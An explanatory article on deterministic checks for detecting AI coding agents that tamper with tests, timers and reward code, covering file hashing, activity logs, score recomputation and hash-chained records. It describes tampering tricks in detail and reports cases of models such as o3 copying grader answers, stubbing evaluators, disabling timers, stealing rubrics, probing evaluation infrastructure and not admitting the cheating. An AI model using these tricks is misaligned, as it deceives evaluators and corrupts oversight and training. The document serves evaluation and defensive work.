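# Deterministic checks for tampering with timers, tests and reward code in AI agent environments

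## What deterministic checks watch in an agent's environment

A deterministic check, or rule, is a fixed program that reads recorded facts about a run and always returns the same verdict on the same record. Evaluators of AI coding agents use such rules to judge whether a score reflects the task. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, and it often works on the same machine as the code that scores it, sometimes in the same directory. It can then raise its score by changing that code instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, use the wider term evaluation cheating for cases where a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. CAISI's *Background*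 to the same study counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. This definition suits rules because they can establish that a file changed but not why.

### From workspace to score

An episode is one attempt at a task. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides the agent into a model, which takes in text and returns text, and a harness, the ordinary code around it. The harness sends the model the task and the history, carries out any tool call in the reply, such as opening a file or running a command, then adds the output to the history and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

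Before the loop starts, a runner copies the task into a fresh workspace. A software task usually consists of a past snapshot of a real repository and a description of a bug. After the agent stops, a grader scores its work. "Grader" here means all the code that produces the score, including tests, timers and reward functions. An evaluator may publish the score as a benchmark result, or a developer may use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, whether the agent fixed the bug or cheated.

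Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, model the sequence as six phases: setup, the agent's work, handoff of that work, computation of the outcome, collection of the reward, and release of logs or feedback. Faults can enter at any phase. A handoff can include an undeclared file, a crash during grading can count as a pass, and released logs can reveal answers to a later run. The agent can also influence the outcome after it stops, because grading most tasks means running its code. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that this code can then alter the tests and reports around it.

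### A small repository and five false scores

Suppose a task asks for a function, merge(), that joins overlapping ranges of numbers, and rewards speed. The workspace holds three files:

```
solution.py        the agent writes merge() here
test_solution.py   asserts merge([(1,3),(2,5)]) == [(1,5)]
timing.py          calls merge() many times, prints the seconds
```

The grader runs the test file with pytest, a common Python test runner. If the tests pass, it runs timing.py and calculates the score by dividing two seconds, the time a slow reference version takes, by the time the script prints. An honest solution that takes one second scores 2.

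The simplest way to tamper with a test is to edit the test file, by changing the expected value or deleting the assertion. A slightly less simple way is to leave the test file alone and interfere with the runner. Pytest automatically loads any configuration file it finds called conftest.py. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) shows how an agent can exploit this in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The grader restores the test files on its list but doesn't remove files the agent has created, so a planted conftest.py survives and can overwrite each test's outcome.

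An agent can tamper with the clock in the same kind of way. Because timing.py imports solution.py, both run in one process, and code in solution.py can replace, or "monkeypatch", the function that reads the time. If the new clock runs a hundred times too slow, the one-second solution appears to take 0.01 seconds and scores 200. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), reports agents overriding the function that returns elapsed GPU time.

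Deterministic checks also watch the exit code, the number that every process passes to the operating system when it ends, with 0 meaning success. Some graders check little else. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), for instance, counts a test script as passed if it ends with code 0. A call to os._exit(0) on the first line of merge() ends the test process with that code before any assertion has run. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) classes this as a reward hack.

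Finally, the agent may find the answer, such as a fast merge(), in another directory, on a public website or in the repository's own history. Gui explains that the history is easy to overlook because resetting a git repository to an older version leaves the later versions in its object store until a clean-up removes them, and one of those may contain the fix.

### Four families of check

File-integrity checks look for changes in protected paths, which are files or directories that the agent has no legitimate reason to change. The check uses a cryptographic hash function to compute a digest of each file, a short fixed-length value that changes if the file does, before and after the agent's work. It then reports each file's name as "unchanged" or "changed", and a line-by-line comparison (a diff) can show what changed. A separate check lists new files, such as a planted conftest.py, because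 they have no earlier digest to compare.

Activity logs record which files a program opened, which processes it started, and which network addresses it tried to reach. The logger may work inside the programming language or at the lower level of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. A rule compares the logged events with a list of forbidden ones and returns the matches. Some tasks forbid the agent even to read a protected path, and only this family of checks detects reads. A host record is a log that evaluators write and keep outside the agent's reach.

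Function-integrity checks observe a running program. *SOL-ExecBench* records the memory addresses of the critical timing functions before the submitted code runs and compares them afterwards. A different address means that something has replaced the function. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code on Huawei's Ascend processors, rejects a run if its timing or profiling functions can no longer be trusted. The same comparison can cover functions that end a process or report a test's outcome. It does not catch the `os._exit(0)` trick above, which calls the genuine exit function too early. Catching that trick takes a rule that requires evidence that the tests finished.

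The last family of checks recomputes the score. An untouched copy of the grader, kept outside the agent's workspace, produces a trusted reference score, and the check compares it with the score reported from the workspace. The result is either a match or the size of the gap. A gap can have causes other than tampering, so Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, label a mismatch "inconclusive" unless a changed digest or a forbidden read accompanies it.

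Verdicts can therefore be more detailed than yes or no. Zheng and colleagues use four verdicts: the run passed its checks; the task offered a way to cheat, but nothing shows that the agent used it; the agent attempted or used a forbidden route; or there is not enough evidence to decide. The second verdict matters because an honest agent and a cheating one can work on the same badly built task and get the same reward.

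### Preventing, detecting, neutralising

An evaluator can handle edits to the test file in the small repository in three different ways, which are easy to confuse. Making the file read-only prevents edits. Comparing digests afterwards detects them. Restoring the original file before grading stops them from affecting the score.

Detecting tampering shows that an agent attempted it, whereas preventing it can leave no sign of the attempt unless the barrier keeps a log. CAISI found models editing the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, to change expected outputs or skip failing cases. The grader restores the tests before scoring, so the edits failed and the scores did not reveal them. CAISI found them by searching the transcripts. Atinafu and Cohen's workspace blocks training code from opening the held-out test data and logs each refusal.

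Preventing cheating can also make honest work harder. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found that hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered agents' scores on honest tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and restored most of the performance on honest tasks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a similar tradeoff with internet access, which agents mostly used to install packages. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline and limits its cybersecurity evaluations to a short list of permitted sites.

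The design by Houlamy and colleagues neutralises tampering more thoroughly than any other in this literature. It copies the agent's files into a fresh environment, runs the code there on the test inputs, and passes only the resulting values to a trusted program elsewhere that holds the expected answers. For merge(), the trusted program would receive the value [(1,5)] and do the comparison itself, so a forged report that all tests passed would have no effect. Clocks are harder to protect because the design treats everything in the environment that runs the code as under the agent's control. Houlamy and colleagues therefore had to leave out four tasks that set a speed target. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), another GPU benchmark, times submitted code with a timer in a separate process that the code cannot reach. This prevents the code from replacing the clock function, as long as the processes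 remain separate.

### Tampering and special-casing

The changes described above to the test file, the runner, the clock and the exit code are all environment tampering, which means changing the grader, its inputs or its surroundings so that the score no longer measures the task. An agent can also cheat by special-casing, which leaves the environment unchanged. For example, it can read the test, which is permitted, and add a line to merge() that returns [(1,5)] whenever the input is [(1,3),(2,5)]. The protected files keep their digests, the log contains no forbidden event, the clock function is intact, and the trusted copy of the grader gives the same undeserved pass as the original. All four families of checks correctly report no tampering.

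Read-only tests did not stop special-casing in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues. In Ghosh's main study, the visible tests contradicted the task, so any pass was a cheat. All 55 cheats that the models produced unprompted were special cases, and none involved an edited test, so an evaluator who relied on digests alone would have recorded all 55 runs as clean. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists hard-coded answers and input special-casing separately from tampering with the test harness.

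Some checks can detect special-casing. One searches the solution for values copied from the tests, but it misses special cases that contain no recognizable test value. Another runs held-out tests on inputs the agent has not seen, which a merge() that only returns one hard-coded answer should fail. However, *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, reports that agents frequently combine a general algorithm with a hack and so pass many of the held-out tests.

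A few tricks have features of both special-casing and tampering. Zhong and colleagues saw models return an object whose equality operator always returns true, so that any assertion comparing it with an expected value succeeds. The code is in the solution file, as it would be for a special case, but the trick is better classed as tampering because it disables the grader's comparison for every input. The early exit is similar, and digests miss both. Restricting what the solution may return stops the always-equal object. *SOL-ExecBench* accepts only plain tensors (arrays of numbers) and no subclasses, and Houlamy and colleagues accept only a bounded piece of plain data.

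Copying a leaked answer differs from tampering because the agent changes nothing and the submitted work may be correct. Hamin and Edelman call it solution contamination and distinguish it from grader gaming, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring. The only deterministic check that might catch it is one on the agent's activity log.

### Transcript monitors and the measures of error

The main alternative to rules is a transcript monitor, a language model that reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and rates how suspicious they are. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI turned to one because it had too many runs for people to read. A monitor can recognise the special case in merge() by reading the code, without a list of forbidden events. But its ratings can vary, and CAISI combines several model reviewers partly to even out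 their occasional errors. A monitor also depends on what the transcript contains. Zheng and colleagues note that transcripts omit facts held by the host machine, such as which files the grader took in, and Houlamy and colleagues warn that an agent could mislead the monitor because it writes its own transcript.

Comparing the two approaches requires a few measures. Recall is the share of real tampering that a detector flags (or of cheating generally, where a study counts special cases too). The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags. Take seven runs, three with tampering and four honest, and a monitor that rates suspicion from 0 to 10:

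| Runs | Monitor's ratings |
|---|---|
| Tampering | 9, 7, 4 |
| Honest | 6, 3, 2, 1 |

If the evaluator flags every run rated 5 or more, the monitor catches two of the three tampering runs (67% recall) and wrongly flags one of the four honest ones (a 25% false-positive rate). Raising the threshold to 7 keeps recall at 67% and reduces the false-positive rate to zero. A threshold of 4 gives 100% recall with a 25% false-positive rate.

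The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the monitor's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen tampering run gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. The monitor correctly ranks 11 of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs here, missing only the one where the tampering run got a 4 and the honest run got a 6, so its AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

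A rule that outputs only yes or no has a single operating point. If it flags two of the three tampering runs and none of the four honest ones, eight of the 12 pairs are correct and four are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. The monitor performs exactly as well as this rule when its threshold is 7, so a detector with a lower AUC can be just as good at the setting an evaluator would choose.

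Whether a flag counts as false also depends on the list of protected paths. Houlamy and colleagues found agents that had changed test files to fit their own code or added new tests, as programmers often do. Where cheating is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags false. Hamin and Edelman give 0.3% as a lower bound on the share of runs that succeeded by cheating on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. At that rate, 10,000 runs would contain about 30 cheats. A detector that caught all 30 with a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag about 100 honest runs, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

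## Recorded cases of tampering and the traces they left

The best-documented early cases of tampering come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Most of the examples involve o3, a model OpenAI released that year. METR had tried its tasks on people and agents beforehand to make them hard to cheat on. In the three examples below, the tampering code was in the program o3 submitted, so digests of the grader's files would have shown no change.

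### Three programs by o3

The first task asked for a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, to calculate running totals. The grader calculated the correct answer itself and compared the kernel's output with it. o3's function searched the call stack, the chain of functions running at that moment, found the grader's answer in memory and returned it. A computer's main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on, so an accurate timer has to call a synchronisation function that waits for the GPU to finish. o3's function also disabled this synchronisation, which made its solution appear to run almost infinitely fast.

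The tampering left two traces, a replaced synchronisation function and an impossible runtime. A function-integrity check would detect the replacement if it ran while the replacement was in place. Comments in o3's code describe a branch for calls where the grader's answer is not available. This branch restores the real synchronisation function, runs a genuine kernel and then disables the function again. Code that can do this could also restore the function just before a check. Copying the answer left no trace in files or logs, because a program can read its own memory without opening a file or making a system call. A limit on plausible runtimes would still flag the run, but it could not distinguish a copied answer from a disabled timer.

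In another run, o3 returned an object from a new subclass of the tensor in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The object had the right shape and number type, so it passed the grader's preliminary checks, and any comparison with another tensor returned "identical". It held a single element and took about zero milliseconds to produce. This is the always-equal object that Zhong and colleagues saw, adapted to pass a stricter grader. Comparing the addresses of PyTorch's functions would probably not detect it, because the override is in the object's class and PyTorch's own functions remain in place. A ban on tensor subclasses, like the one in *SOL-ExecBench*, would detect it, and the near-zero runtime is again suspicious.

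The third task was to write a program that solves programming-contest problems in Rust. o3 replaced the evaluation function with a stub that always reports success. Its first stub failed because the scoring script required an asynchronous function, so o3 rewrote the stub to match. The finished program returned a minimal piece of Rust for every problem and printed an accuracy of 1.0.

Here a function-integrity check would detect the replaced evaluator. A trusted reference score would also expose it, but only if the trusted grader received the Rust solutions and nothing else. If an untouched copy of the scoring script loaded o3's program into its own process, it would also load the stub and report the same perfect accuracy. The copying kernel would likewise pass an untouched copy of its grader. For this kind of tampering, running the submitted code in a separate process matters more than keeping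 the grader's files intact.

### Counts by task

METR counted instances of reward hacking by an earlier version of o3 on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, and HCAST, a much larger collection of software tasks.

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | 6 of 24 (25%) | Overwriting the timer or copying the grader's answer |
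| Rust contest problems | 12 of 28 (43%) | Replacing the evaluator or looking for leaked solutions |
| Optimise LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 (100%) | Computing the answer in advance and storing it, so that the script appears fast |
| **All RE-Bench** | **39 of 128 (30%)** | |
| Number-list steganography | 6 of 18 (33%) | Hiding data in an extra attribute of a custom list |
| File recovery | 2 of 6 (33%) | Writing in Python and ignoring the C template |
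| **All HCAST** | **8 of 1,087 (0.7%)** | |

Much of this was not environment tampering. Neither HCAST example changes the grader, and neither does storing an answer in advance. If the examples are typical of their tasks, at most 18 of the 47 hacked runs interfered with a grader or looked for its answers. Some of those 18 were mistaken attempts in the Rust task, where o3 often tried to read solutions that it wrongly assumed were there. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but acknowledged that they might not be cheating. An access log would record the failed read, but an evaluator would still have to decide how to classify it.

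Other checks can detect an answer stored in advance. If the answer is in a separate file, a check for new files would list it, and a rerun in a clean workspace without that file would show the script's real speed.

Reward hacking was about forty times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that this is because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to try. METR's other possible reasons are that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that it ran them with a different harness. These counts cannot separate the effects of the three, although the effect of hidden tests in *ImpossibleBench* gives some independent support to the first.

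### How METR found them

METR manually read the RE-Bench runs with unusually high scores. When it found reward hacking in one, it read every run on the same task. It found far more cases this way, because many attempts at reward hacking had failed and so had not produced a high score.

A score threshold is about the simplest deterministic check, but it cannot detect tampering on a pass/fail task, because an honest solution and a forged pass both score 1. Many HCAST tasks are pass/fail, and none allows a score above 1, so METR had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the HCAST runs and report suspected cheating. Score thresholds and Claude's reports both produced so many false positives that METR used them only to choose runs for people to review.

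METR compared the score rule with the prompted model on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Together they found five genuine cases. Both methods found two of these, the prompted model alone found another two, and the score rule alone found one.

These figures don't measure recall, because the five cases exclude any that both methods missed. If the methods miss cases independently, the true total can be roughly estimated. The model found two of the three cases that the score rule found, which suggests that it finds about two thirds of all cases. It found four, so the total would be six, with one still undetected. Independence is doubtful, because a well-disguised attempt that earned an ordinary score would tend to escape both methods, so six is more likely to be too low than too high. METR warns that its counts may be a significant underestimate and calls its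 prompted monitor crude.

### Early exits, disabled assertions and failed edits

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes models that, during training, ended the test process early with a success code. The only trace this leaves is the missing record of completed tests. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025), the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards before training it in real programming environments. The case is therefore good evidence that such tricks can earn reward from graders that developers use, but it reveals little about how often a model would discover them unaided.

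The training also changed the model's behavior outside the tests. When the researchers asked the trained model to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. An undetected exit can therefore do more harm in training than in an evaluation, where it only inflates a score.

CAISI found its cases in evaluation logs it had collected for other purposes, without trying to provoke cheating. In these logs, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by removing checks from the code or adding logic for the test cases. In one, a bug caused an assertion in the repository to fail, and o4-mini commented out the assertion. Digests help little here because the assertion was in code the agent was allowed to edit. A diff would show the deletion, but a rule against deleting assertions would also flag honest repairs that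 make an assertion unnecessary.

Successful cheating was most common on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a specified vulnerability. The grader checks only for the effect, for example that the server has stopped responding. Several models overwhelmed the server with traffic instead of using the vulnerability, and Hamin and Edelman found successes of this kind in at least 4.8% of the logs. The corresponding figure for grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified was 0.2%. Recomputing the CVE-Bench score would not have exposed the cheating, because the server really had stopped responding. A network log would record the traffic, but a rule would need a description of the intended attack to distinguish that attack from a flood of traffic.

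Failed attempts were much more common than successes. Besides the test edits described earlier, o3 tried to make the tests import a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair. One way was to add a file called sitecustomize.py, which Python loads automatically when it starts. A list of new files would reveal this file, just as it would reveal a planted conftest.py. None of these attempts succeeded.

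### Cases from 2026

Several of the cases reported in 2026 involve reading hidden material, whereas most of o3's tampering involved replacing functions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects a number of these cases from METR's reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, trying various ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. Evaluators have to rely on activity logs and barriers around the grader in cases like these.

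o3 had also been unusually easy to catch because it described its strategies openly, in its output and in code comments. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR found similar descriptions in the model's private reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less luck with newer models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it tested for cheating on hacking tasks attempted it, and that the models often did not reason about the cheating beforehand or reliably admit it afterwards. A reviewer who depends on the model's own words would miss some of these cases.

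In another case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A record of the workspace alone would not have captured the whole incident. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. According to Rogero, whose account relies on a conference talk about the incident, OpenAI had been unaware for over two months of earlier unauthorised activity on one of its internal systems. This is a strong reason to log the services around a workspace as well as the workspace itself.

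### Two benchmarks of cheating in general

Two projects from late 2026 attempt to compare models, which case reports do not allow. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine agents on ten categories of task, from mathematical proofs to chess. Most tasks contain a planted clue that leads to an answer or to forbidden help. The overall cheating rate ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

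These rates cover all cheating, not only tampering. In most categories the agent cheats by reading something, such as a colleague's protein designs. In the software category it cheats by looking for the existing fix. Another category measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion. Some categories also count manipulating the score as cheating, but the published rates do not report it separately.

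Checking an access log could catch many of the forbidden reads, but a list of forbidden paths would not reproduce the benchmark's verdicts. In the mathematics tasks, an agent may list the names of the files in a planted archive but cheats if it reads even their first few bytes. In the creative-writing task, it may test the grader on the other candidate's story as long as it never sees the text, keeps nothing derived from it and discloses the test. Whether a file access counts as cheating can therefore depend on what the agent does next. For this reason, Phan and colleagues use a language model to judge some environments and recorded events to label others.

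Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December with a similarly broad definition of reward hacking. The tracker counts a model as reward hacking if the model exploits weaknesses in the objectives or scoring to get a favourable outcome without completing the task. The lowest rates, all for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, range from 0.7% to 9.5%. At the high end, the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

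Both projects found large differences between models, but they report different rates. GPT-6 Astra is in Gray Swan's lowest group, at 9.5% or less, and scores 47% on CheatBench. Both figures could be right, because small changes to the set-up can affect these rates a lot. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell to 2.8% when Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompts. But when METR tried a similar request on o3 in 2025, the share of runs in which it planned to hack stayed at 80%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% in Meta's own harness and 96.6% when Phan and colleagues ran it in a general-purpose one.

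Phan and colleagues also point out that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. Another environment will have different opportunities, so a low rate does not justify leaving out file or process checks there.

### Rates and unnoticed cases

Collecting more cases is not enough to calculate how often agents tamper. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but there is no count of the comparable runs in which nothing happened. Such lists also include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so they probably overrepresent blatant tampering, like o3's annotated kernel. Even when evaluators know the number of runs, as METR did for o3, the rate they find depends on which tasks they chose and how closely they looked.

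The number of unnoticed cases could be large compared with the number of known ones. METR (2025) published MALT, a dataset of agent runs that includes 103 known examples of unprompted, general reward hacking. It also includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed to be benign, without reviewing them by hand, because it had neither detected nor induced any problem behaviour in them. Based on the runs that people did review, METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong, or roughly 490 runs. Some of the mislabelled runs would contain other behaviour that METR was looking for, such as giving up early, but if a quarter of them were reward hacking, the unnoticed cases would outnumber the known ones.

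## What hashes, logs and signed records can prove

Computer security researchers studied untrusted programs long before coding agents existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run any program, whereas earlier defences had tried to keep outsiders off the machine. A coding agent has much the same access as that user, because it has to run code to do its job.

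Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a table of what is allowed. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". In the small repository with merge(), the agent's row would let it write to solution.py but only read test_solution.py.

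A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson found that GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this check while it worked on the user's behalf. The system and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and attackers had repeatedly broken into it.

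Rules that only detect tampering still need a record that meets the first two requirements, because an empty log proves little if the agent can edit it or act without being logged. Almost nobody meets the third requirement today, because modern operating systems are far larger than GCOS III. Zheng and colleagues trust the operating system and the container software to enforce the controls they report (a container is an isolated environment on a host machine, where agents usually work). Test attacks don't remove the need for this trust because, as Anderson pointed out, a system's security is still unknown after a team of attackers fails to break into it.

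### File integrity step by step

The standard procedure for checking files comes from Tripwire, a free tool for Unix systems. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, explain that they wrote it after a series of break-ins over the internet, when administrators struggled to find all the backdoors that intruders had left. It needs little adaptation for agents:

1. List the protected paths and the attributes of each that must not change.
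2. Before the agent starts, compute a digest of each file and store the digests and attributes on the host.
3. When the agent finishes, stop its container, including any background processes.
4. Copy the workspace to the host and recompute the digests from the copy.
5. Compare the two sets and report every changed, missing or new file.

The digests have to be on the host. Kim and Spafford note that an intruder who can change the stored values can defeat the scheme, and they recommend keeping the values on read-only media. The hashing program needs protection too. Tripwire doesn't use the machine's own comparison tools, because an intruder could have replaced them. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't run the hashing command inside the agent's container.

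The digest also has to be long enough to resist trial and error. Finding a changed file with the same n-bit digest this way takes about 2^(n−1) attempts on average. On a workstation of the time, Kim and Spafford could match a 16-bit checksum of the Unix login program in 0.42 seconds and a 32-bit one in four hours. Among 254,686 ordinary files, they found more than 24,000 accidental collisions with the 16-bit checksum and none with the 128-bit digests. Ghosh uses SHA-256, whose 256-bit digests make a trial-and-error search infeasible.

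With a digest of that length, the weak point is the list of protected paths. An evaluator who lists only the test files misses several other things that can change a score:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Runner configuration, including new files | It can change which tests run and how the runner reports them |
| Start-up files and installed packages | Python may load them before any test |
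| File types and link targets | A listed path can become a link to a different file |
| Permissions and owners | A change can let another program write to the file later |
| Environment variables and search paths | They can decide which program or library a name refers to |

Environment variables belong to running processes, so no file digest covers them. The easiest solution is to start the grader with a fresh set.

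Incomplete lists are a common problem, and the planted conftest.py exploited one in SWE-bench. Zheng and colleagues found several ways to tamper even when task files were read-only, including modified packages, import hooks (code that changes how Python finds modules) and path shims (substitutes that the system finds before the real program). Adding each newly discovered trick to the list doesn't show that the list is complete. Anderson made the same criticism of operating systems whose developers had added security controls piecemeal.

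A safer approach is to list the few files that the agent may change and protect everything else. Forgetting to list a file then causes a false alarm instead of a missed change. Tripwire works partly like this, because naming a directory covers everything in it. Some administrators listed the root directory, which covers the whole machine.

The drawback, Kim and Spafford warn, is that long reports can hide the important changes. Administrators told them that files seemed to change for many unforeseen reasons. The list of permitted changes for merge() has one entry, but such a list is much harder to write for a task that lets the agent edit any source file and install packages.

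Digests also can't show whether a file was read. Kim and Spafford suggest planting "trap files" and watching their access times. But an agent with enough control over its container could reset those times, so a log kept outside the container is better evidence.

### Changes between two snapshots

Comparing hashes taken before and after a run shows whether a file's final contents match the original, but it can't detect edits that the agent undid in between. For example, an agent could change the expected value in test_solution.py during its third tool call, run the tests, and restore the original file in its fifth. The two hashes would match even though the tests ran against an altered file.

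The edit may not affect the final score if an outside grader runs only after the agent stops. It does matter if the agent can submit work partway through and be scored by tests in the workspace, because that false score remains after the file is restored. A developer who plans to train on the run may want to know about the edit in either case.

Hashing the files after every tool call would reveal both the edit and the restoration, and would show which tool made each change. Ghosh, who found a few edits of this kind, added these extra hashes in a later study. The amount of computation grows with the number of calls. For 200 protected files and 30 calls, the evaluator computes 6,200 digests instead of 400. A change made and undone within one call would still go undetected, and one call can run a long script.

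A file can also change between being checked and being used, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An evaluator might hash test_solution.py, find it intact and start pytest a second later. During that second, a process the agent left running could replace the file. Stopping every process first and then grading the same copy that was hashed, as in steps 3 and 4, prevents this. Ghosh does this by copying the workspace only after the container has stopped.

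This fix doesn't help once grading begins, because the submitted code then runs alongside the tests, after the last digest check. o3's fake evaluator worked at this stage. A reference monitor checks each access as it happens, rather than relying on one early check. An evaluator who wants something similar needs a log of the run.

### Where to put the logger

Suppose the agent runs a script, solve.py, that opens a file of hidden labels and contacts a website. The evaluator could record this from several places:

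| Logger | What it records | What it leaves out | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the Python process | The function call, the filename and the line of code | Other processes and code that bypasses Python | The submitted code |
| Tool-call log | The command, its output and its exit code | What the script did without printing it | Anyone who can write to the log |
| System-call trace | Files opened, processes started and addresses contacted | The purpose of each action and reads of the program's own memory | Anyone who controls the operating system's kernel |
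| Network counter on the host | The number of packets | The program, the destination and the content | Anyone who controls the host |

A hook inside the process gives the most detail about the code and adds only a little work to each logged operation. But it fails Anderson's first requirement, because the submitted code runs in the same process and may be able to disable it. A forbidden access in this log is useful evidence, but an empty log could mean either that nothing happened or that the hook stopped working.

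The tool-call log takes almost no extra work to collect because the harness already handles every call. Zheng and colleagues rely on it for the agent's actions, which happen inside a container that their host recorder can't monitor. Their program splits each shell command into parts and extracts the filenames and network addresses. If it can't interpret a part, it marks that part as opaque, and the run can't pass the check. Their method does not cover raw network sockets, which a program can use to connect without any address appearing in the command.

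Rules that interpret the text of commands can also misread them. One of Ghosh's early rules treated a Python variable called nc as netcat, a networking program. When the agent ran the tests and then printed a file in the same command, a later scorer used the exit code from the printing, so it recorded a pass even if the tests had failed.

A system-call trace avoids most of this guesswork. It covers programs in every language, so it would show solve.py opening the labels even though the tool-call log has only the script's name. It still doesn't show why a file was opened, because an agent that opens test_solution.py to understand the task makes the same system call as one looking for values to hard-code. The trace also contains many irrelevant events, because an ordinary test run opens a lot of library files.

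Tracing slows each call it records, which is a particular problem when the task rewards speed, because it can change the time that the grader measures. The evaluator could trace the agent's work and leave the final timing run untraced, but then no trace covers the submitted code when tampering with the clock would help most. Zheng and colleagues recorded only events that could affect the reward, not every system call. The fixed-rule part of their check takes less than two minutes and needs no language model.

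Network counters are simpler and harder for the agent to falsify. Ghosh's containers had no network access, but the kernel counted the packets that programs tried to send. In one run, the counter registered two packets that appeared in no other record. They probably came from a harmless check by pip, Python's package installer, for a newer version of itself. The counter proved that a program had tried to use the network, but not that the agent had intended to.

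A proxy, a server that all outgoing traffic must pass through, can log the destination of each request and sometimes its content. It takes extra work to set up and delays each request. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy may log only which site the program contacted, so a rule could not distinguish downloading a package from downloading a leaked answer from the same site.

### Chaining the records

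A log on the host is safe from the agent as long as the host is secure. But evaluators may copy the log, store it for months or publish it, and readers may want to know whether anyone has changed it since. A hash chain allows them to check. It gives each record a hash calculated from the record itself and the previous hash:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here `r_i` is record i, `H` is the hash function, `||` means joining two pieces of data, and `h_0` is a fixed starting value. Substituting each hash into the next gives the formula for three records:

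```
h_3 = H(H(H(h_0 || r_1) || r_2) || r_3)
```

The last hash therefore depends on the content and order of all three records.

A toy hash function shows what happens when someone alters a record in a log. Each record has a one-digit code, and the starting hash, `h_0`, is 0. To get the next hash, we write the record's code after the previous hash, square the resulting number, and take the remainder after dividing by 97. The second record in this log is "write test_solution.py", with code 7. Someone changes it to "write solution.py", with code 3, to hide an edit to the tests.

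| Record | Original code and hash | Altered code and hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read solution.py | Code 4: 4² → 16 | Code 4: 4² → 16 |
| 2. Write a file | Code 7: 167² → 50 | Code 3: 163² → 88 |
| 3. Run the tests | Code 2: 502² → 95 | Code 2: 882² → 81 |

If the forger changes only the record, anyone who recalculates the chain will get 88 where the log has 50. If the forger also recalculates the later hashes, the log will be consistent but will end in 81 instead of 95, and only a reader who has the original final hash will notice. The chain can therefore prove that the log is unaltered only if someone keeps the final hash where a forger can't change it.

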